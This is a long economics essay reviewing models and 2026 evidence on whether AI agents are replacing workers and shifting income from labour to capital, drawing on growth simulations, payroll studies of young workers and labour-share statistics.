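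If machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business, the three simulations give almost identical results for 75 years. Growth rises from 2 to about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above the old trend. People could not tell from growth figures which row of the table applied until about 2100. If every industry instead improved like the computer industry, growth would be close to 10 percent a year by 2040, and income in the model would become infinite before 2060 unless people kept some tasks permanently.

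Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds strong reasons in Jones's work to expect modest effects on growth in the medium term. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that AI researchers and chief executives instead expect a large effect within decades or even years, and attributes most of the disagreement to economists' belief in weak links.

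Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that Jones underestimates how general AI will be. Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent. Bayesian Investor also questions the fixed list of tasks in Jones's model.

The objection about generality is serious. A combine harvester did one kind of work, so firms removed bottlenecks one machine at a time, and Jones and Tonetti's estimates come from that history. An agent that can read, write and plan could remove many office bottlenecks within a few years. But it couldn't rewire a building or run a kindergarten class. Jones and Tonetti give both as examples of work that people will probably still do for decades. In their formula, unlimited automation of 95 percent of tasks multiplies output by only about 3.6 when σ is 0.3.

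### Which part of a job disappears

If people keep some tasks, their pay depends on which ones. David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Expertise* (2026) that when machines take over part of a job, the effect on pay depends on whether the remaining work needs more or less expertise than the old job did.

Suppose agents settle all of an insurer's simple claims, such as cracked windscreens, and leave the disputed ones to people. The claims people handle are now harder on average. Some handlers can't do that work and leave, and the rest earn more because fewer people can replace them. But if agents learn to judge disputed claims too, and people only phone customers with the result, many more people can do the job. It will then pay less, even though each handler handles more claims.

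Automation's effect on clerks' wages has depended on which tasks it removed. Autor and Thompson compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two jobs with many tasks that machines could do. Automation removed the simpler part of accounting clerks' work, and their wages rose while their numbers fell. It removed the more expert part of inventory clerks' work, such as computing prices, and their wages fell while their numbers grew.

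Job counts can therefore mislead in either direction. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, say the same technology can make elite occupations harder to enter and others easier.

In *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman is also somewhat less pessimistic than he was a few months earlier about capital gaining at the expense of labour. He is more worried that AI will reduce the reward for many traditionally valuable skills. If he is right, labour's share of income could hold up while many people who trained for years lose much of their pay.

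### When few human tasks are left

Bottleneck tasks raise wages only while there are enough of them to keep workers busy. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages as machines take over a growing share of tasks. Each newly automated task makes the economy more productive, because plentiful machines replace scarce workers. It also pushes the displaced workers into the remaining tasks, where each extra worker adds less. In the model, the productivity gain is larger at first, so wages rise, but the crowding later outweighs it and wages fall.

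The table applies their formula to an economy with ten machines for every worker, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and machines that match a worker at any task they can do. Output and wages are measured relative to an economy where people do every task.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
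| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks and then fall, even though output keeps rising and some work still requires people. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, there are as many workers for each human task as machines for each automated one. Workers are then no longer scarcer than machines, so a worker earns the same as a machine.

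Having more machines per worker delays the fall in wages. With 100 machines per worker, workers stay scarce until machines can do 99 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation, which crowds workers into fewer tasks, and investment, which supplies the machines that make workers in those tasks valuable.

They simulated four versions of the race. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages nearly keep up. If machines can do everything after 20 years, growth reaches 18 percent a year, but wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are over. With the model's starting values, they end up nearly two thirds below where they began. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

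In the fourth version, agents take over a large share of tasks very quickly, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains. Wages collapse as in the five-year version. Investment then catches up, workers become scarce again around the ninth year, and wages resume growing. This would be little comfort to someone who lost a job in the third year, but it means that a sudden fall in wages wouldn't prove that human work was no longer needed.

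Korinek and Suh also find that wages can fall even if human tasks never run out. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, investment eventually becomes unprofitable and can't keep up with automation. In a simulation where the owners of such a resource receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines.

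When AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks, there is too little compute to do them all, so owners of compute earn very high returns. In Korinek and Suh's model, these returns fall as firms build more compute, until it earns the same as other capital. This may take a long time, and it depends on firms being able to keep building.

### When machines could do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what people would earn in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do all economically valuable work. He assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining AGI in economic terms.

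Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, from supplementary work, such as live performance, hospitality and crafts. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work. He concludes that machines will eventually do all the bottleneck work, because a growing economy would need more of it than a fixed number of people could supply. People may continue to do some of the supplementary work.

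Wages don't fall to zero, because compute always has other uses. Suppose an agent needs two chips running year-round to do a claims handler's job, and each chip could produce $30,000 of other output in that time. Employing the handler frees both chips, which makes the handler worth $60,000 a year to the insurer. Supplementary workers earn less than the value of the compute that could replace them, since otherwise firms would replace them.

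The limit on wages doesn't rise as the economy grows. If compute grows a hundredfold, output eventually grows about a hundredfold too, but the handler still saves only two chips. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo raises the possibility that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, and Fortune (2026) reported this as his paper's argument. But people who kept such jobs would have steady wages while the economy grew, so their share of total income would shrink.

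Restrepo's figures suggest this would take a while. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. All the world's computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match 8 billion people. By the estimates he cites, it grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and roughly another thousandfold since. An agent may need much less compute than a brain to handle insurance claims, so workers in some jobs could reach their limit long before then.

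How people reach the limit depends on whether compute or AI ability is scarce. If AI can do a job before there is enough compute to do it widely, machines take over gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute, and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and AI is still learning, each breakthrough can replace a group of workers at once. The last task that only they can do may pay very well, but its pay drops suddenly when AI learns it.

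Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so competitive employers must pay them at least as much in total. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations doesn't contradict this, because the two models have different starting conditions. Restrepo's workers begin with no compute, and his proof covers an economy in which compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with plenty of machines, which become more valuable elsewhere as automation spreads. After the collapse, their wage is exactly what they would earn with no machines.

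Today's workers work with trucks, hospitals and offices, so they have more to lose than the workers in Restrepo's model. A zone without AI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for these resources and for land. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails when other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help produce more of them. His result also depends on competition, which a single dominant developer would remove.

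### Work that people keep for themselves

Humans might keep some jobs because people want a person to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines became able to do everything. These jobs could account for the permanent 3 percent in Jones and Tonetti's simulation.

Restrepo doubts that many such preferences would last. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human one. Korinek and Suh similarly suggest that leaving cases to human judges could become hard to defend if machines were demonstrably fairer.

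Society could also keep jobs for people by limiting automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that cared only about wage growth would leave automation alone for the first 14 years and then slow it down, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all the output it could have had. A country that chose this would also have to coexist with others that hadn't.

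## Whether agents are replacing workers so far

In three of the four positions, agents replace workers on a large scale, and in the fourth they probably don't. The evidence up to late 2026 covers four things: what agents can do in tests, how much more workers produce with AI, how much more their firms ship, and how many people have jobs. A gain in one doesn't have to lead to a change in the next. An agent might pass a test of claims handling without any insurer trusting it to make a payment. If insurers did trust it, each handler might settle twice as many claims, and whether any handlers lost their jobs would depend on how many claims came in.

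### What agents can do in tests

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of what agents can do by themselves. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an agent. The agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which it would succeed half of the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the best model's horizon was about an hour, and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months for six years.

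The newest estimates of agents' time horizons are much less reliable because the best agents can complete nearly all the tasks in the test. Suppose a test has 200 short tasks and only five that take a person more than two days. If an agent completes all the short ones, its estimated horizon depends on the other five, and one more success or failure could move the estimate by many hours. Such a test can show that an agent's horizon exceeds a certain length, but not by how much.

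An employer couldn't decide whether to replace workers from a time horizon alone, even a reliable one. An agent that fails half of the time is useful where mistakes are easy to spot, as in code with automatic tests, but a liability where they are hard to spot. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite end, while a claims handler spends part of the day working out what a customer meant.

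### What workers produce and what firms ship

Programmers took up agents early, so much of the evidence on output comes from them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer, who measured output in pull requests, told them to double it within a year with the help of AI. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for others to check.

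He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice. Across the company, output had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting up their work.

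The doubling is probably not all due to AI. When He and colleagues controlled more strictly for other changes at the company each month, the gain at the developers' actual level of use was about 50 percent. The company also didn't assign AI to developers at random, and the early adopters were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using it. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry. In earlier experiments they cite, people with AI finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster, but in one field study experienced open-source developers worked 19 percent slower with it.

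Much of the extra work fell to code reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment. Within months of the announcement, software was reviewing more changes than people were. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. Review was a bottleneck, and the company got past it partly by automating it too.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. At those rates, each release takes more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may make releases bigger or better, which a count of releases would not show, and some may be waiting for review.

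Whether a 30 percent rise in productivity eliminates programming jobs depends on how much more software customers buy. A firm that only needs to ship as much as before could do it with 23 percent fewer people. If lower prices lead its customers to buy 30 percent more software, the firm needs as many people as before. Lower prices may well attract new software buyers. An insurer is more likely to cut claims staff after the same gain in productivity, because cheaper claims handling doesn't increase the damage that customers claim for.

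### What employers report

About 18 percent of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau. That figure includes any use, so a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its claims department on agents. It puts only a loose limit on how many workers agents could have replaced, because large employers adopt AI first and a few of them could cut many jobs.

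Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, a Serbian news report, summarises an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. Among employers that used AI, 39 percent had added staff over the past year and 11 percent had cut staff. Of those that cut staff, only 9 percent said AI was the main reason, and another 24 percent said it played a smaller part. Employers that cut staff mainly because of AI were therefore about 1 percent of all those using it.

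Firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, so the 39 percent doesn't show that AI creates jobs. Managers may also not know, or not want to say, why they let people go. According to Kurir, 47 percent of employers whose cuts were influenced by AI said the cuts had fallen more on people early in their careers, and 9 percent said the opposite.

Freelancers are easier to replace than employees, since a customer can stop buying without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent. It also cites research that found demand fell sharply for freelance writing and translation but rose by 24 percent for machine-learning programming.

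### Young workers in exposed jobs

Much of the argument about replacement is over employees in their early twenties whose work AI could plausibly do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied them using records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models might take over.

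Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations, so there was no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the three least exposed. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

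The 19 percent is a difference in growth between more and less exposed jobs, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed ones. The total number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss them from those jobs at a higher rate than before. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed jobs as in others.

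Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people in each occupation used Anthropic's Claude. Young workers' employment fell more in occupations where people more often handed tasks over to Claude, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in that measure. Occupations where people worked alongside Claude showed no such pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence that AI is involved, but they say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap.

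Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in ways that could explain slower hiring. The table shows how much the gap between the most and least exposed groups of occupations shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for some of those differences. The gaps are in percentage points and cover workers aged 22 to 25. Results in italics are not statistically significant.

| What they controlled for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
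|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | *−5.9* |
| All three | *−8.0* | *−5.1* |

Education is the only control that changes the estimates much. Language models are best at the written knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's real effect. It may also remove effects unrelated to AI, such as the damage the pandemic did to students' schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this control as the ends of a range.

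The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points at ADP's customers, but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau household survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the household survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed jobs. ADP's sample leans towards larger firms, and some young people those firms didn't hire may have found similar work elsewhere. In 2024, the Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which may explain part of the difference.

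Atkinson and Yamco (2026) reached a similar conclusion at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. They found some link between AI exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers, and they think it has raised overall unemployment only slightly.

### Working from home as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many studies have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI could help with, and remote work spread first. Remote work makes it harder for experienced staff to supervise and teach beginners, so employers get less out of hiring beginners.

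Lambert and Schindler collected 243 million records of new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They scored each occupation for remote work and for AI. Financial analysts, for example, score one standard deviation above the average for remote work, and carpenters one below. Considering remote work alone, they found that juniors' share of new hires had fallen about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations like financial analyst than in ones like carpenter. AI scores alone predicted a fall of about the same size. When Lambert and Schindler included both scores, the effect of remote work stayed and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often until they couldn't distinguish it from zero.

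They also checked what employers had done, since a score only measures what is possible. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors from 2023 to 2025 than similar firms that didn't.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach a different conclusion using payroll records. Their result barely changes when they control for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's measure, as the table shows. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler identified juniors by the position and work history on a résumé, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

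Bank tellers and receptionists can't work from home, but AI could do much of their work, so jobs like these help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that can't be done from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. Remote work can't directly explain that difference, so it probably isn't the whole cause. Lambert and Schindler don't claim that it is, and their results cover only how employers divided hires between juniors and seniors up to 2025.

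### Telling replacement from a hiring slump

An insurer might stop hiring junior claims handlers because an agent is doing their work. It might also stop because it is receiving fewer claims, is cutting costs after a rise in interest rates, or still has too many staff from a pandemic hiring spree. The number of young handlers falls in every case, so researchers can't identify the reason from headcounts alone.

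One way to test whether AI is replacing workers is to compare jobs it could do with jobs it couldn't, because a general slump should affect both. By this test, there is little evidence of replacement in Canada. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Statistics Canada compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI could substitute for people. In jobs with a lot of coding, it fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

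Germany looks more like the United States. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the ifo Institute, a German economic research centre, counted about 279,000 people aged 20 to 24 working full time in occupations highly exposed to AI in the third quarter of 2022. The number has since fallen by 14 percent to 239,000. Over the same period, total employment rose by 1.8 percent in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4 percent in the least exposed. So German employers were not cutting exposed work in general, though they may have wanted fewer beginners to do it. Ifo's researchers say they still need to examine demographic change and longer training as other possible reasons for the decline among young workers.

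Across the European Union, the slowdown affected workers aged 30 to 49 about as much as younger ones. Infobae also reports that Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, measured the share of workers who had recently started a job. Between 2022 and 2025, that share fell from 17.9 to 15.9 percent for people aged 15 to 29 and from 10.2 to 8.9 percent for people aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger drop in proportion. Eurofound's younger group covers a wide age range, though, so its average could hide a problem confined to people in their early twenties.

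In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to track unemployment among the Americans who should be most at risk from AI, graduates aged 22 to 25. They studied June, July and August 2026, when most new graduates look for work. Unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. The result was the same when they added graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. They found some sign of higher unemployment in 2026 in occupations that suit remote work. But a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a café counts as employed, so graduates could be losing access to jobs exposed to AI without any rise in unemployment.

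### When the decline began

If AI is the cause, the decline should start when employers begin using it and grow as it improves. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline started too early to fit this pattern. In the ADP data, exposed jobs for young people gained about 13 points relative to other jobs in the first months of the pandemic, up to mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The end of that boom could explain the first 13 points of the loss, but not the other 17, which took exposed jobs below their 2018 and 2019 levels.

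*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds no evidence that occupations exposed to AI were already losing young workers before generative AI. It also explains that the choice of starting date matters a lot because young people in less exposed jobs lost far more work early in the pandemic. A study whose data begin before those jobs had recovered will record the recovery as a relative decline in exposed jobs, even if nobody in an exposed job was affected.

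The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, which makes it hard for researchers to separate the effects of higher rates from those of AI. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025. It also finds that industries with high exposure to AI are not unusually sensitive to interest rates.

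The same paper reports that when ChatGPT came out, hiring of young people to replace departing staff in exposed industries fell abruptly relative to hiring of older workers. A firm that wanted to replace people without dismissing anyone would leave such posts empty. But few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months, and the first version of ChatGPT couldn't do a whole job. Some may have reduced hiring because they expected AI to improve, or because they were already cutting costs.

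The timing is even harder to explain by the use of agents. The shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured was already 15 percent in July 2025, when the developers in He and colleagues' study began to use the coding agent Claude Code. It grew by four percentage points over the next year. Agents can therefore have caused only a small part of the shortfall, though chatbots may have contributed to most of it.

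### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Researchers can also compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't. If AI is replacing young workers, the firms that use it should be hiring fewer of them than the other firms.

Agents weren't replacing workers in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours, according to Lambert and Schindler. Social Europe reports that they also found that young people's employment fell in exposed occupations, but that the firms that adopted chatbots weren't driving the fall. Something else must explain most of it, at least in Denmark during the chatbot years.

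Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, that since the end of 2022 young people's hires on permanent contracts in France have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Contract terminations have fallen too. Firms that say they use AI intensively have had about the same total employment as other firms, but this doesn't rule out a shift from younger to older staff within those firms.

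*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2026) did find such a shift in American firms. The paper counted a firm as using AI if the firm advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. In those firms, junior employment fell relative to senior employment, mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors. The result may differ from the Danish one because a firm that advertises for such people is probably changing its work more than one whose staff use a chatbot.

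Comparisons between firms are especially unreliable for measuring how agents affect jobs, because firms that adopt agents can cause layoffs at rivals that don't. Suppose an insurer adopts agents, cuts its premiums and takes customers from a rival without agents. The rival lays off claims handlers, while the insurer with agents keeps all of its own. A researcher comparing the two would conclude that agents protect jobs, although agents caused the layoffs.

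Measuring output along with jobs would help show whether agents are replacing workers. If agents have replaced some of the insurer's handlers, it settles as many claims as before and spends more on agents, whereas if it has fewer handlers because customers have left, it settles fewer claims. A study could follow claims settled, spending on agents and the number of handlers in the same firms, starting before they bought any agents. It would also have to follow their competitors, to catch jobs lost there. He and colleagues' records are an example of such data for one company's output, but measuring the effect on jobs would require records from many employers.

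### New jobs show up late

Replacement also creates jobs, but statistics record lost jobs sooner than new ones. A claims handler dismissed by an insurer leaves its payroll at once, while the new firm that later employs the handler may take years to find customers and start hiring. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that employment data will therefore overstate the damage from AI for years.

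One possible precedent is the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, American firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs annually, while existing firms lost a net of nearly one million. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later accounted for 42 percent of all payroll jobs. In the industries most exposed to automation, existing firms had fallen behind by 1982, and new firms caught up only later. The evidence that they caught up is weak, because by 1998 the margins of error are larger than the estimates.

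Esposito and Zhang built a model in which AI makes existing work cheaper and makes more new products worth attempting. If AI suddenly became much more efficient, paid hours would immediately drop by 4.6 percent. If the same gain spread over seven years, which is how they describe adoption so far, hours would fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. In this model, a small effect on employment today is weak evidence of the final effect, which depends on how much people choose to work as they get richer.

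They then checked data on jobs gained and lost at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026, and found no difference between industries with more and less exposure to AI. Esposito and Zhang point out that slow adoption would produce this result, and so would AI having no effect at all. (Both are affiliated with the AI company micro1.)

Evidence that AI is creating firms comes from studies of business applications and registrations, which have risen by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI can do some of the work of founding a company. But these figures don't measure jobs, and a founder who uses agents for bookkeeping, customer service and coding may hire far fewer people than founders did in the 1980s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early research suggesting that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs, so even a large number of new firms might offer few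 jobs to the young people established firms have stopped hiring.

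## Whether income is moving from workers to owners

Workers in the United States now receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since 1947. The labour share of output outside farming was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was about 56.5 percent in 2017, and much of the recent fall came before companies had AI agents or even ChatGPT.

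The Bureau had published an even lower figure for the previous quarter, the second. *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reported its first estimate of 52.9 percent, and *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gave the later estimate of 52.8. In November the Bureau revised pay and output back to 2021 to match new national accounts. The labour share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit, and the revised indexes of both imply about 53.4 percent for the second quarter. That 0.6-point revision is as large as the fall between the first and second quarters.

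### What pushed the share down in 2026

The labour share falls when pay per hour grows more slowly than output per hour and prices combined. The table gives growth in each at annual rates. The shares before the third quarter of 2026 come from dividing the Bureau's labour cost index by its price index.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | +6.0% | +5.1% | +4.0% | +2.9% |
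| Output per hour | +1.2% | +1.4% | +2.1% | +3.6% |
| Price of output | +3.0% | +4.2% | +7.0% | +2.0% |
| Labour share | 54.1% | 54.0% | 53.4% | 53.0% |

More than half of the 2026 fall in labor's share came in the second quarter, when prices jumped. Productivity grew at 2.1 percent that quarter, about its average rate since 1947, so firms were mostly charging more for their output rather than getting unusually large gains from each worker. The third quarter looks more like automation, because output grew at 3.7 percent a year while hours worked barely changed. But productivity had grown even faster in the third quarter of 2025 and then slowed to 1.2 percent, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

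Tariff refunds may explain some of the second-quarter jump in profits. Common Dreams' *Latest Data Shows Ultra-Rich Continue to Win While Working Class Gets Crushed* (2026), relaying an advocacy group's analysis, reports that companies were receiving refunds of tariffs that the Supreme Court had ruled illegal. A refund raises a company's profit without changing how many workers it needs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that profits rose by 384 billion dollars in the second quarter and 206 billion in the third. If all the refunds had been paid in the second quarter, profits should have fallen back in the third, but some refunds may have arrived later.

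### Why the published shares differ

Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in the Hindustan Times. Gross domestic income is everything that people, companies and governments earn from production in the country. Workers' share peaked at about 58 percent in 1970, and 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which it is below half.

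The Bureau of Labor Statistics gets a higher figure partly because it counts some self-employed income as pay. Suppose a self-employed plumber earns 90 dollars an hour and employees in the same sector average 50. The Bureau counts 50 dollars as pay and the other 40 as capital income. The share of gross domestic income counts only employees' pay, so it counts none of the plumber's 90 dollars as labour income. If the plumber used agents to handle bookings and earned 100 dollars an hour, both measures would assign the extra 10 dollars to capital, although a worker earned it.

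The two measures also cover different parts of the economy. The Bureau leaves out government and nonprofit organisations, which lowers the labour share because they spend most of their money on staff. It also leaves out housing, which raises the share because rent goes to owners and almost nobody is employed.

Depreciation makes a larger difference. If a data centre earns 10 billion dollars in a year and its chips lose 3 billion in value, gross domestic income includes all 10 billion, but the owners are only 7 billion better off. National income subtracts depreciation. Based on the Federal Reserve's *Distribution of National Income* (2026), employees' pay was 61.4 percent of national income in 2022, 62.1 percent in 2024 and 61.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025. On this measure, workers' share barely changed in the three years after ChatGPT's release. These figures end before the price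 jump of 2026 and predate the latest revisions, so they can't show whether the most recent fall in workers' share remains after subtracting depreciation.

### Causes older than AI

The labour share started falling in the 1970s and fell faster in the 2000s. Economists have several explanations that don't involve AI, and all of them could still apply.

One possible explanation for a falling labour share is the growth of what economists call superstar firms, which are very productive and need few workers relative to their sales. Suppose one very efficient insurer pays 40 percent of its output to workers and all the others pay 70 percent. If the efficient insurer grows from a fifth of the market to two fifths, the industry's labour share falls from 64 to 58 percent, although no insurer has changed the share it pays. David Autor and four co-authors made the best-known case for this explanation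 in 2020. They found that the labour share had fallen mainly because sales moved to firms where it was already low, and that it fell most in the industries that became most concentrated.

AI could speed up this process, since large firms adopt it first. But the link that Firooz and colleagues found between AI hiring and concentration disappeared after 2018, which makes it less likely that AI has worked mainly through superstar firms so far.

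Trade can lower the labour share too. Suppose an American furniture maker adds 80 dollars of value to each table and pays 60 of it to workers. It then moves assembly to China and keeps only the design work at home. Design adds 50 dollars of value to each table, and 20 of that goes to designers, so the firm's American labour share drops from 75 to 40 percent.

Workers have also lost bargaining power as unions have shrunk. Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute partly blames workers' reduced leverage for the recent fall in real wages, according to Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence*.

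The labour share has fallen faster recently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' indexes imply that it fell by about 2 percentage points between 2017 and 2024, and by another 1.5 points in the two years or so since. If it had stayed at its 2024 level and output were the same, pay would be nearly 3 percent higher, or about $2,300 a year for a claims handler earning $80,000. AI may have caused some of that loss, but probably not most of it, because much of the fall coincided with the price jump and agents had done little to employment by then.

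### Looking for AI in the pay figures

Anna Wong, chief US economist at Bloomberg Economics, thinks AI may be holding down pay. Hourly wages rose by only 3 percent in the year to November 2026, which she considered too little for a labour market with 4 percent unemployment. She also pointed to the gap in raises between goods and service industries, since AI would probably slow wage growth more in office work than in factories and on building sites. But employers also cut 6,000 jobs that month, so weak demand for workers could explain slow wage growth without AI.

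The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures don't show the same gap. In the year to the third quarter, pay per hour rose 4.4 percent in manufacturing and 4.5 percent in nonfarm business as a whole. Pay here includes benefits and bonuses, which may have gone mostly to well-paid staff, so ordinary wages in services could still be falling behind.

The productivity data fit an AI explanation better. Output per hour rose by 0.4 percent in manufacturing, compared with 2.1 percent in nonfarm business, so most of the gain came from outside factories. However, the Bureau warns that it measures output differently for the two sectors, and many things besides AI affect productivity in services.

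AI can also lower the labour share without replacing anyone, because building it is so profitable for some suppliers. Suppose a chip maker sells 10 billion dollars' worth of chips that cost it 3 billion to make, and the buyer spreads the expense over five years. The chip maker records a 7 billion profit straight away, while the buyer records a cost of 2 billion a year. Their combined profits rise by 5 billion in the first year, before the chips have earned anything. If purchases stopped, the chip maker's profit would disappear and the buyer would still have four years of costs to record.

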